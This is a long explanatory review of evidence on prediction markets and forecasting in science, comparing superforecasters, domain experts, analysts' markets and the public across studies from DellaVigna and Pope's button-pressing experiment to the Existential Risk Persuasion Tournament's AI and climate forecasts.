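Thicke was not persuaded. He asked why anyone should add another short-term incentive if science already overemphasises the short term. He thinks science works pretty well despite its faults, so people who want to rebuild it should first show clear benefits. He doesn't object to small markets on whether psychology findings will replicate. I suspect the disagreement is mostly about how badly science works now. Someone who thinks academia routinely rewards the wrong people will accept risks that Thicke won't.

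*Who's afraid of prediction markets?* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, defends Thicke against the charge of comparing markets with perfection, since he explicitly compares them with science as it is. But it finds no evidence in his paper that markets would cause worse problems than the ones they are meant to solve, and calls his objections "more theoretical than actual". One reader of the post raised another theoretical objection, that markets could encourage the yes-or-no thinking about hypotheses that many statisticians want to get rid of, because a contract needs a sharp criterion, such as whether an analysis will give a p-value below some threshold. For the same reason, the reader argued, markets leave little room for exploratory research.

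One of Thicke's conditions now partly holds, because US exchanges take large bets on the weather and the climate. As he expected, these bets are on short-term, quantitative questions. This doesn't show that climate scientists have changed their research or become more secretive, and the public calculations by Brown and Hausfather are two small counterexamples. Thicke's argument is a good reason to start with small stakes and watch what scientists do, but a weaker reason never to try, because he doesn't estimate how large the damage would be.

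### What a probability leaves out

Critics also point out that scientists produce explanations, which people often need more than forecasts. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on British policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Story, the government adviser Dominic Cummings said that some of the most useful material he received was qualitative information about what was going on, rather than forecasting, and that it helped officials think about their options. Story adds that someone worried about a new disease wants to know how it is likely to spread and how to prevent it, as well as a probability for future case numbers.

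This is one adviser's opinion, reported secondhand, but the reasoning is strong. An engineer designing an earthquake-resistant building can't do much with a forecast of a 20% chance of an earthquake by 2040. The engineer needs to know how the ground will move, and IFP notes that this always requires a geologist.

Conditional forecasts, such as how many people will die if schools close and how many if they stay open, might seem to a defender like a guide to action, but they are easy to misread. Suppose that closing schools cuts deaths by a fifth in any outbreak, and that the government closes them only in severe ones. A severe outbreak would kill 10,000 people with schools open and 8,000 with schools closed, while a mild one would kill 2,000 with schools open. Perfect forecasters would predict 8,000 deaths if schools close and 2,000 if they stay open. A minister who took this as advice would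 keep schools open, and 2,000 more people would die in a severe outbreak. Somebody has to run an experiment or understand how the disease spreads to separate the effect of a policy from the reasons for adopting it.

Story's own essay, *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, describes a related problem. Forecasters like questions with unambiguous resolution criteria, such as whether, before a given date, North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles, but decision-makers want to know how worried they should be about North Korea, or what to do about it. Somebody also has to think of a question before anyone can forecast it, so forecasting platforms are a poor source of warnings about risks nobody has noticed.

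Story worked on the Good Judgment Project and thinks highly of superforecasters. He says that his superforecaster friends were right early about masks, airborne transmission and the arrival of vaccines, but that they shared most of these insights on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings. He compares tournaments to the ancient Olympics, which showed who was good at fighting but weren't a model of how to fight a battle. So his complaint is about the format, and it leaves open the possibility that good forecasters could do some of the explaining too. (He has an interest in this conclusion. The Swift Centre, where he works, asks panels of well-calibrated forecasters to choose their own subquestions on a large topic and explain their reasoning.)

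Hanson could accept nearly all of this, since he expects academics to keep publishing papers. But it counts against the view that a page of odds could replace those papers.

### Forecasting results before anyone knows them

Some economists are enthusiastic about forecasting and want to use it within science. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) gave three reasons for researchers to routinely collect forecasts of a study's results before the results are known.

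People often say a finding was obvious all along, but nobody can check this unless someone recorded what people expected beforehand. Earlier forecasts show how surprising the result was and how far it should change people's views.

Forecasts can also make it easier to publish studies that find no effect. Suppose experts expect a training scheme to raise employment by 6 percentage points, but an experiment finds an effect of zero, give or take 2 points. A result that would look like a failure to find anything when compared with zero now shows that the experts were wrong, which makes it much more interesting.

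The third use is choosing what to test. DellaVigna and colleagues imagine a team helping a city recruit a more diverse police force. The team has a dozen ideas but only enough potential applicants to test three. If it has tracked its members' past forecasts, it can give more weight to the members whose forecasts were accurate and drop the ideas that look least promising.

The three economists built a website for this, the Social Science Prediction Platform. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of "Obviousness" with Prediction Platforms*, researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and other people, mostly professors and graduate students, predict the results. The researchers can look at the predictions before they run the study, in case people disagree about something worth measuring, or wait and compare them with the data. By June 2026 the site had collected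 76,313 predictions about 150 studies. The topics are practical and specific, such as how a tax exemption on food in Papua New Guinea would affect prices.

Chris Blattman of the University of Chicago used such a survey before a ten-year follow-up of an anti-violence programme. In a comment on the Social Science Prediction Platform, he says that neither the forecasts nor the results were what his team expected, and that the survey helped show why the findings mattered. Don Moore, a professor at Berkeley, had larger hopes for the platform, which does not use bets. In *Were those experiment results really so predictable?* (2019), he suggested that it could help establish a scientific consensus for later research to build on. Hanson wanted betting odds to do something similar.

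### Button-pressing for pennies

The best-documented example is an experiment on what makes people work hard. For *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Everyone received a dollar, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 18 versions of the instructions, which offered different rewards or encouragement.

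Before looking at the full results, DellaVigna and Pope asked 314 academics to forecast them, and 208 gave complete answers. The academics saw the average scores for three versions: 1,521 points with no extra pay, 2,029 with a cent for every 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents for every 100. They then predicted the other 15. Five of the academics, chosen at random, would each receive $1,000 minus 1/200 of their mean squared error in dollars, so missing every score by 100 points would cost $50. Like the Brier score, this payment rule rewards people for stating what they expect.

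| Reward | Average score | Experts' average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A gift of 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 | 1,709 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | More than 200 points too low |
| 1 cent to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,907 | 1,894 |
| A 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 | 1,941 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | About 2,150 | 2,007 |

The average forecasts were good, ranking the six versions without private performance pay in the correct order. The largest error was about very low pay. Paying a cent per 1,000 points raised effort by 24%, but about 35% of the experts expected it to produce less effort than no extra pay.

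A simple economic model did much better on this question. It assumes that people press buttons until the reward for another point no longer covers the effort, which gives

effort = ((s + p)/k)^(1/γ),

where p is the pay per point, s is the motivation people have without pay, and k and γ describe how quickly the task becomes tiring. DellaVigna and Pope estimated s, k and γ from the three scores that the experts had also seen. The value of s was tiny, and γ was about 33, so multiplying pay by ten multiplies effort by 10^(1/33), or about 1.07. Cutting pay from a cent per 100 points to a cent per 1,000 should therefore reduce the score from 2,029 to about 1,893. The actual score was 1,883.

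This supports the critics' point about explanation, because a theory with three parameters beat the average forecast of 208 experts. But this is only one question, and the theory works here because it leaves out any offence people might take at low pay. The experts' disagreement was about whether to leave that out.

DellaVigna and Pope also made predictions from the published literature, using 42 papers on 8 of the comparisons. The average error of these predictions was more than twice the experts'. Weighting the papers by how often others had cited them made the predictions worse. Only one of the papers used workers from a site like Mechanical Turk, so the experts may have done better partly by adjusting for the setting. Still, the result suggests that scientists' judgement contains useful information that a reader could not get by averaging the findings in their papers.

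### Whose forecasts are worth having

The companion paper, DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017), looks at who forecast well. Across the 15 versions, the experts' average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts achieved much of this gain in accuracy.

Among the experts, full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and neither citations nor earlier research on the topic improved accuracy. Undergraduates, MBA students and Mechanical Turk workers made larger errors than the experts, mainly because they misjudged the general level of the scores, but they were just as good at ranking the versions. The workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, against 0.83 for the experts.

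Past accuracy was a better guide. DellaVigna and Pope used people's effort, confidence and accuracy on some of the forecasts to pick out the undergraduates and PhD students likely to do well on the rest. The top fifth had errors about 15% smaller than the experts'. This fits Hanson's argument about track records. However, the task was artificial and forecasters spent only a few minutes on it. DellaVigna and Pope think that experts might do relatively better on questions where institutional details matter, such as those about health insurance.

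*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers more realistic studies. It analysed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was again quite predictive. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

Forecasters also overestimated the effects on average. Researchers choose a sample size based on the effect they expect, so overestimates can make studies too small. A study designed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect has only about a 29% chance if the true effect is half as large. A team that knows how much its forecasters tend to overestimate can correct for it and recruit more people.

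A group of experts can be much better than a single expert at choosing between policies. *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* used 9,295 forecasts by 863 academics about experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Given two policies, 65% of individual experts could tell which would have the larger effect, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time.

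*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) is less favorable to expert forecasters. It draws on five sets of forecasts, including some of DellaVigna and Pope's, and reports that the scientists had no advantage over simple models. If that holds generally, a team choosing which ideas to test might do as well with a formula as with scientists' forecasts, though it would still need forecasts to find out what people believed before the study.

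Markets have also forecast the judgements that scientific institutions make. Munafò and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, ran a market on how 33 British chemistry departments would fare in the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise in which expert panels grade universities' research. A market costs much less than the panels, but it needs their verdicts to settle the bets. A cheaper system might have panels assess a random sample of departments and use market prices to grade the rest, much like Hanson's audit lottery. Those prices would still reflect any biases the panels have, since traders make money by anticipating those too.

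### Supplements to expertise

Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, takes a similar position on the large commercial exchanges. In a *Nature* article of June 2026 that Scientific American reprinted, he calls markets "potentially helpful forecasting supplements" but not substitutes for models, peer review or expert judgement. He thinks that markets are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge, and that a price may reflect short-term sentiment or the wording of a contract.

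After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. By June it had fallen to 5%. Vaithi Arumugaswami, an infectious-disease researcher, called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low", and the epidemiologist Bill Hanage said that such bets reveal something about how the public feels. Fear may explain the 19%. The 5% is harder to interpret, because someone certain that there would be no declaration had to tie up 95 cents for seven months to gain 5 cents. Traders have little reason to correct a small probability when the return is so low, so a price is least able to replace an expert when the probability is small.

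Even Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, is careful about some comparisons with experts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who are both at the company, write that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual intelligence analyst in a comparison from 2013 and 2014. They do maintain that the Good Judgment Project's best methods for combining forecasts beat the analysts' own prediction market.

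### Where the three views part

Supporters of replacement, critics such as Thicke, and economists who want forecasting inside science disagree about how accurate forecasts are, and their arguments also depend on accuracy to different degrees. Hanson and Alexander's argument holds only if market prices are at least as good as the best scientific forecasts, because otherwise outsiders should consult those forecasts instead. Thicke could concede that prices are this good for short-term questions and keep his other objections. DellaVigna and colleagues' proposal requires much less accuracy, because a record of what scientists expected is useful even when they were wrong.

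A crowd might also be accurate only because scientists keep supplying it with data, models and papers. In that case, cutting science to pay for markets would eventually make the markets less accurate. Hanson answers that a large enough subsidy would pay for experiments as well. Borghesi's view makes more sense if most traders read work that someone else funded.

One disagreement is about how much of science can be turned into questions with a deadline and a rule for resolution. The Social Science Prediction Platform largely avoids this problem because each of its surveys is paired with a study that should provide the answer. A market meant to show the state of scientific opinion would have to cover theories that no single study can settle.

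Hanson and Thicke both think that large stakes would change what scientists work on and when they reveal their findings, but they disagree about whether this would be good. The economists' surveys carry little risk of such changes, but they give people little reason to spend more than a few minutes on a forecast. Higher stakes would encourage more effort, and they would also attract people who already know the answer or who profit from a misleading price.

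## Generalist forecasters against experts in politics and epidemics

If Hanson is right about track records, people with good ones should forecast about as well as specialists, even on the specialists' own subjects. Many supporters of forecasting think researchers have already shown this. They usually cite two real but often misdescribed results, one from a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the other from a contest in which amateurs are said to have beaten American intelligence analysts by 30%.

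### Experts and dilettantes

Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* counts almost 300 experts and over 28,000 predictions. In *Expert Political Judgment*, he compared the experts' accuracy with that of random guessing, simple statistical models and less specialised people.

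Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin summarised Tetlock's results for IFP. Regional specialists were not much better than random guessing at predicting their own region's future, and they did no better than a group Tetlock called "dilettantes". The statistical models did better than the people.

The dilettantes in Tetlock's book were also experts with doctorates, answering questions outside their precise area. Undergraduates did far worse than either the dilettantes or the experts answering within their area. The word "dilettantes" suggests well-read amateurs, and Tetlock doesn't define it until the last appendix. Leech remembered them as amateurs until he checked the book. He explains his mistake in the discussion under *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review of the evidence by Arb, the research consultancy that he and Yagudin run.

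So the book suggests that deeper specialisation adds little to the forecasts of someone who already has a lot of relevant training, not that the training is useless. It couldn't test whether skilled amateurs match experts, because nobody had yet identified any skilled amateurs. Identifying them took tournaments with thousands of participants and hundreds of scored questions, and IARPA's didn't begin until 2011.

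### Where the 30% came from

David Ignatius's November 2013 Washington Post column, *More Chatter Than Needed*, reported that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average analyst, even though the analysts had access to intercepted communications and other classified material. His source was an unnamed participant in the project. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper for the company Good Judgment, still put superforecasters' advantage at "over 30%".

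The detailed evidence people cite for the claim is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and three colleagues. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than 20% of its questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so he can hardly have seen its results. They suggest that he might have seen figures from the previous season, but they don't know.

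Goldstein and colleagues compared the project's forecasts with those of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on the US government's classified network. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), analysts there traded in points instead of money, and some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020. The comparison covered 139 questions that both groups answered between August 2013 and May 2014. The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts' market, a difference of 34.7% before rounding.

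The two scores came from very different ways of combining forecasts. Good Judgment's best method, All Surveys Logit, was a prediction poll. It averaged the most recent forecasts from selected participants, weighted by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and then pushed the average closer to 0% or 100% ("extremising"). The analysts' score came from an ordinary market price.

Goldstein and colleagues also chose All Surveys Logit in hindsight as the best of about twenty methods, and the best of that many can look good by luck. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it, so choosing the best one in hindsight probably explains little of the gap.

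The aggregation method probably explains much more. Good Judgment also ran a market for ordinary forecasters, and Leech and Yagudin consider this the fair comparison because the analysts used a market too. The amateurs' market was about 10% more accurate than the analysts', but the difference was not statistically significant. A simple average of the project's forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. The amateurs' one-third advantage over the analysts therefore depended on how the project combined their forecasts.

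The project's researchers reported in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) that, among forecasters without secret information, their best algorithm beat the plain average of an untrained control group by 60%. Arb therefore thinks the same algorithm would have improved the analysts' forecasts a good deal too. This is plausible, but nobody outside the government can check it, because much of the data is classified. Goldstein and colleagues offered other possible explanations, including that Good Judgment paid its forecasters and that analysts may trust secret information too much.

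Scoring may also have contributed. The study averaged each question's Brier score over the days it was open, which can reward people for exaggerating. In an extreme case, a question is scheduled to stay open for ten days, and the event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day and no chance after that. The first day's forecast determines the whole score if the event happens, because the question then closes, but counts for only a tenth of the score if it doesn't. A forecaster who wants the best expected score would therefore forecast 71% on the first day rather than 20%. Good Judgment rewarded its poll participants on this basis, while both markets used Hanson's scoring rule, which doesn't have this problem.

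### Were they superforecasters?

Arb's review originally described the study as a comparison between superforecasters and analysts. A reader, Tim Oliver, objected that All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin at first defended the wording, partly because a 2017 paper by the project's own researchers had described the result the same way. Good Judgment then confirmed that Oliver was right, and Arb corrected the review.

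Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler argue from indirect evidence that a superforecaster market would probably have beaten the analysts' market comfortably. All Surveys Logit beat the analysts' market by 34.7%. The following season, the project gave the superforecasters their own market, and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of All Surveys Logit.

This comparison answers the objection about aggregation, though it requires some guesswork about a different year. It also introduces a difference in selection, because superforecasters were the top 2% of a large pool, while the analysts' market was open to a broad range of intelligence staff. A fairer comparison would use a market restricted to the analysts with the best records, but no study has reported one.

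It is also unclear how far the analysts' market represented experts. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on forecasting in government, noted in response to Arb that analysts tend to specialise, while the questions covered a wide range of topics. An analyst who followed politics in the Horn of Africa could bet on the price of the rouble. Analysts may have kept to subjects they knew or used the market as a break from them.

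### The analysts' market against the analysts' reports

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the analysts' market. Each report gave the consensus of some of the most expert analysts on its topic, drawn from several agencies.

The reports expressed their forecasts in words, such as "we cannot rule out" that one group will confront another's militia. Five experienced analysts read the reports and wrote down the probability that each one implied, ignoring their own views. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to the outcome than those the analysts inferred from the reports.

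Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, thought it premature to conclude from this seemingly good evidence that a crowd forecasts better than a small group of specialists, even when all of them work in intelligence. The readers' average Brier scores when interpreting the reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with their scores when giving their own opinions. That correlation could be misleading with only five readers, but if it is roughly right, a report's measured accuracy depended heavily on who read it.

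Traders also had more recent information than the report's writers, because Stastny and Lehner used the market price on the day a reader finished, which could be months after the report was written. The researchers also asked readers for a second estimate that took current events into account, but this estimate depended even more on the reader's judgement.

The market had little influence, whatever its accuracy. One official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. Of the 25 national security professionals they interviewed, 56% mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities as a barrier, much as Story would have predicted.

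### Ukraine

In the IFP article, Leech and Yagudin describe a strong counterexample to the broader lesson Ignatius drew from the 30% figure, that good predictions don't necessarily depend on secret data. From early December 2021, US intelligence called the risk of a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable", and later "very high". Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

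The American warnings were public, so the forecasters knew what the intelligence agencies believed. But they couldn't see most of the evidence and had to decide how far to trust agencies that had been wrong about Iraq. This made their job much harder than it was for someone with access to the evidence.

One invasion is weak evidence of average accuracy, and people remember this case because the crowd did badly. But it suggests that insiders are likely to have an advantage when a few people make a decision in secret, as they did in Moscow. Past frequencies of war were a poor substitute for knowing their plans.

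### Forecasting outbreaks

The most informative comparison on disease comes from a tournament run by Hypermind, a forecasting company, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, describe 15 months of forecasts by 562 volunteers, from January 2019 to March 2020. The 61 questions covered 19 diseases and asked, for example, how many US states would have high levels of flu-like illness. (Leech and Yagudin give the number of problems as 217, but that is the number of possible answers.)

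Public health professionals made up 54% of the participants, and another 15% had other health-related backgrounds. Hypermind also invited people who had done well in its political and business markets. Of the 132 invitees who took part, only 11 had any professional background in health.

The final top ten consisted of four public health professionals, three people from other health fields and three Hypermind forecasters with no health background. Health professionals therefore took seven of the ten places, almost exactly in line with their share of the participants. Hypermind's recruits took five places, though they made up under a quarter of the participants. This suggests that forecasting skill mattered more than medical knowledge, but ten people is a very small sample. If Hypermind's selection made no difference, its recruits would still take five or more places about 6% of the time. The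 winner was one of only five participants who were both Hypermind recruits and public health professionals.

An unpublished follow-up compared the groups more systematically. According to IFP, the experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, and experts who also had forecasting experience were the most accurate. A 3% gap over 61 questions could be luck, so the forecasters and the experts were probably about equally accurate. Arb found no other study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts.

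How the forecasts were combined mattered far more. These are the average Brier scores for the 54 questions that opened after Hypermind's forecasters had joined. Most questions had several ordered answers, so the scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for every answer still possible | 0.465 |
| Average participant | 0.466 |
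| Plain average of all participants | 0.331 |
| Plain average of the most recent 30% of forecasts | 0.276 |
| Weighted and extremised average of recent forecasts | 0.245 |

No individual beat the last of these. The average participant, probably a health professional, did no better than a rule that gave equal probability to every answer still possible. The rule dropped an answer as soon as events ruled it out, whereas the researchers carried each person's last forecast forward until that person changed it. Many participants presumably knew enough about disease to beat this rule but didn't log in to update their forecasts.

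### COVID-19

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Metaculus ran a tournament, the Lightning Round, on questions that infectious disease experts were also answering. Metaculus users generally did better than the experts, according to *2020 forecasting in review*. Leech and Yagudin likewise write that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting the number of US cases and deaths by particular dates. They add that an anonymous user gave one of the earliest warnings about the virus, while many public health experts were playing it down.

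The Metaculus users forecast as a hobby, whereas the experts were dealing with a pandemic. Sell and colleagues make a similar point about their own tournament, that people with public health jobs have less time for forecasting in an emergency. This makes the results weaker evidence that the experts knew less, but they are still useful to someone who needs a forecast in an emergency, because experts will be busy then too.

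Members of the public without forecasting experience did much worse. In April 2020, Recchia and two colleagues (2021) surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople. Everyone made four numerical predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic's effects by the end of the year. The experts were more accurate, even compared with the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test.

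The experts were still badly overconfident. Recchia and his colleagues asked each expert for four ranges, each with a 75% chance of containing the right answer, so about three of the four should have contained it. On average 1.8 did, and the experts mostly underestimated how bad the pandemic would get. Wider ranges would have helped, and forecasting tournaments teach people to give them. This fits the Hypermind tournament, where experts with forecasting practice did best.

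Letting anyone bet doesn't seem to be enough to produce accurate forecasts. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) found that markets on infectious disease questions were less accurate than very basic statistical forecasts.

### Social scientists and social change

Specialists in politics and medicine did better than untrained members of the public, but social scientists had trouble doing so in two tournaments organised by Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked 86 teams of researchers to predict up to 12 American trends month by month for a year from May 2020. The trends included life satisfaction, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. Both the teams and 802 laypeople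 recruited online received just over three years of past data.

Grossmann and colleagues scored each forecast by dividing its average error by the typical error, in past data, of predicting no change from one month to the next. If a measure usually moves by 2 points a month and a team's forecasts miss by 3 on average, the team scores 1.5. Overall, the scientists' scores did not differ significantly from the public's. The scientists did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of gender bias, and no better on the other eight trends.

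The researchers also tested three mechanical rules: predict the historical average, extend a straight line, or start from the last value and add random changes like those in the past. The scientists beat all three rules on only one of the twelve trends. In a second tournament, which began six months later with 120 teams and more data, they beat all three on five trends. But their errors on polarisation were about twice those of the straight line.

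At least one of the three rules roughly matched or beat the scientists on 11 of the 12 trends in the first tournament and 8 in the second. This comparison is a little unfair to the scientists, since nobody knew in advance which rule would work for which trend. It is fairer to compare them with the average performance of the three rules, which they beat on 7 trends in the second tournament.

Teams did better if they had published on the trend in question, combined several disciplines, used simpler models, or relied on past data. So specialised knowledge helped somewhat, but the experts did not consistently beat ordinary members of the public. The tournaments did not include superforecasters.

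The results also complicate Hanson's case for track records. Only one of the most accurate teams in the first tournament was among the winners of the second, perhaps because the records were so short. Teams in the first tournament forecast an average of about four trends, while Good Judgment's researchers needed about twenty questions to identify accurate people.

### What Arb concluded

In Arb's review, Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. But they found surprisingly few studies comparing skilled forecasters with experts, and most were poorly analysed or hard to check. Some studies used experts who had goals besides accuracy, while others had too few experts to make a good average.

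They also gave a 33% chance that the bar for being a top forecaster is low, so that an expert with basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly could match the best generalists. They gave a 40% chance that expertise brings significant returns in more complex fields such as machine learning.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies didn't include superforecasters, so one can't conclude much about superforecasters from them. He also thought it was a mistake to treat superforecasters and experts as rivals, because combining their forecasts gives the best results. The first objection is correct, and it also applies to anyone who uses those studies to promote superforecasters. Combining the two is good advice, but a client who can afford only one still needs to know which to choose.

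By 2023, in the IFP article, Leech and Yagudin sounded more favourable. They thought the best forecasters probably had an advantage of at least 10% over experts who had never trained in probabilistic forecasting. That seems too strong for the evidence they give. The 10% gap between the amateurs' and analysts' markets was not significant, and the disease tournament found 3%. (Yagudin co-leads a forecasting group, Samotsvety, so he has some interest in the answer, though he also did much to debunk the most flattering figure.)

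They have a better argument for consulting forecasters, one that doesn't require forecasters to know more than experts. Because forecasters have public scores and most experts don't, a minister may in practice have to choose between the best forecaster and an average expert. From the same fact, Ruhl concludes that forecasting platforms are most promising as a way to find the real experts.

### Why fair tests are rare

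Several faults recur in these studies, and each can produce a gap as large as the ones they report. One is combining the two sides' forecasts by different methods. In the Hypermind scores, replacing the plain average of all participants with the full algorithm cut the error by 26%, with the same people and the same knowledge. A study that uses the algorithm for one crowd and a plain average for the other could easily report a large difference between two equally good crowds.

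Unequal updating has a similar effect. For example, two groups might both give an event a 30% chance on the first day of a 100-day question. After 20 days, news makes the event unlikely, and one group lowers its forecast to 5%. The other group answered only a single survey, so its forecast stays at 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the first group's average daily Brier score is 0.02 and the second's is 0.09. The first group looks more than four times as accurate, although both started with the same forecast.

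Most studies also have too few questions to detect small differences in accuracy. Suppose the difference between two crowds' Brier scores has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across questions. Over 139 questions, as in Goldstein's comparison, the average difference would have to reach about 0.025 to be statistically significant. A 10% improvement on the analysts' market would be only 0.023. Researchers would need more than 300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and still more if many of the questions depended on the same event, such as a pandemic.

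The questions can also be too easy. Arb describes a comparison of the analysts' market, individual intelligence experts and the public exchange Intrade, based on 152 forecasts. Intrade scored so well that, if its prices were well calibrated, a typical price must have been below 4% or above 96%. A test can't separate good forecasters from mediocre ones when almost everyone knows the answer.

Self-selection is harder to correct because it can favour either side. Experts who volunteer for a tournament probably like forecasting more than their colleagues do, which makes experts in general look better than they are, so Leech and Yagudin think the Hypermind result may understate the forecasters' advantage. But the leading specialists may be too busy to take part. Researchers could partly correct for this by paying randomly chosen experts to forecast, and by using past scores to pick the best experts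 and the best generalists.

A later tournament avoided a few of these faults. From 2022 to 2024, according to Futurescape's *The tournament*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted trends in public health, war, the economy and climate change. They could revise their answers after seeing their teammates' predictions, and in the second and third years they learned how accurate they had been. But four subjects over three years provide few independent tests. For two of the subjects, the official data came out so late that some first-year "predictions" were about a period that had already passed.

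*Predicting progress*, which appears to report on the same tournament, found that people who recognised the limits of their knowledge were more accurate, while intelligence did little to predict accuracy. Accurate participants wrote about past frequencies and uncertainty, while inaccurate ones tended to be generally pessimistic. Seeing other people's varied predictions didn't improve accuracy, although teamwork had helped in the Good Judgment Project. The main source for a wider range of subjects, including risks from AI and nuclear war, is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the tournament's first results from 169 experts and superforecasters.

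## Superforecasters and scientists on AI, climate technology and biology

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly from universities, research labs and think tanks. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-term forecasters held particular views about humanity's long-term future.

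The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and revised their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had the same months to update their forecasts, which removes one of the faults that spoiled earlier comparisons.

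### A tie on 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Other accounts give a total of 59 questions, so the figure of 172 presumably counts each date separately. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the median person to the 57th percentile, and was not statistically significant.

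Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is equivalent to dropping from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

On these 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

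The most striking misses were about AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
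| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

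The experts were more accurate on AI, while the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. A general tendency among superforecasters to expect less change than experts do would explain both results, since it would have helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. The overall tie is therefore little help to someone with a question about only one of these subjects.

These four outcomes are a reason to give AI experts somewhat more weight than superforecasters on AI. The experts gave the outcomes between about 2 and 4 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and a factor of 2 to 4 is a better estimate. The experts were still badly wrong about the Olympiad.

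### Accuracy and views on extinction

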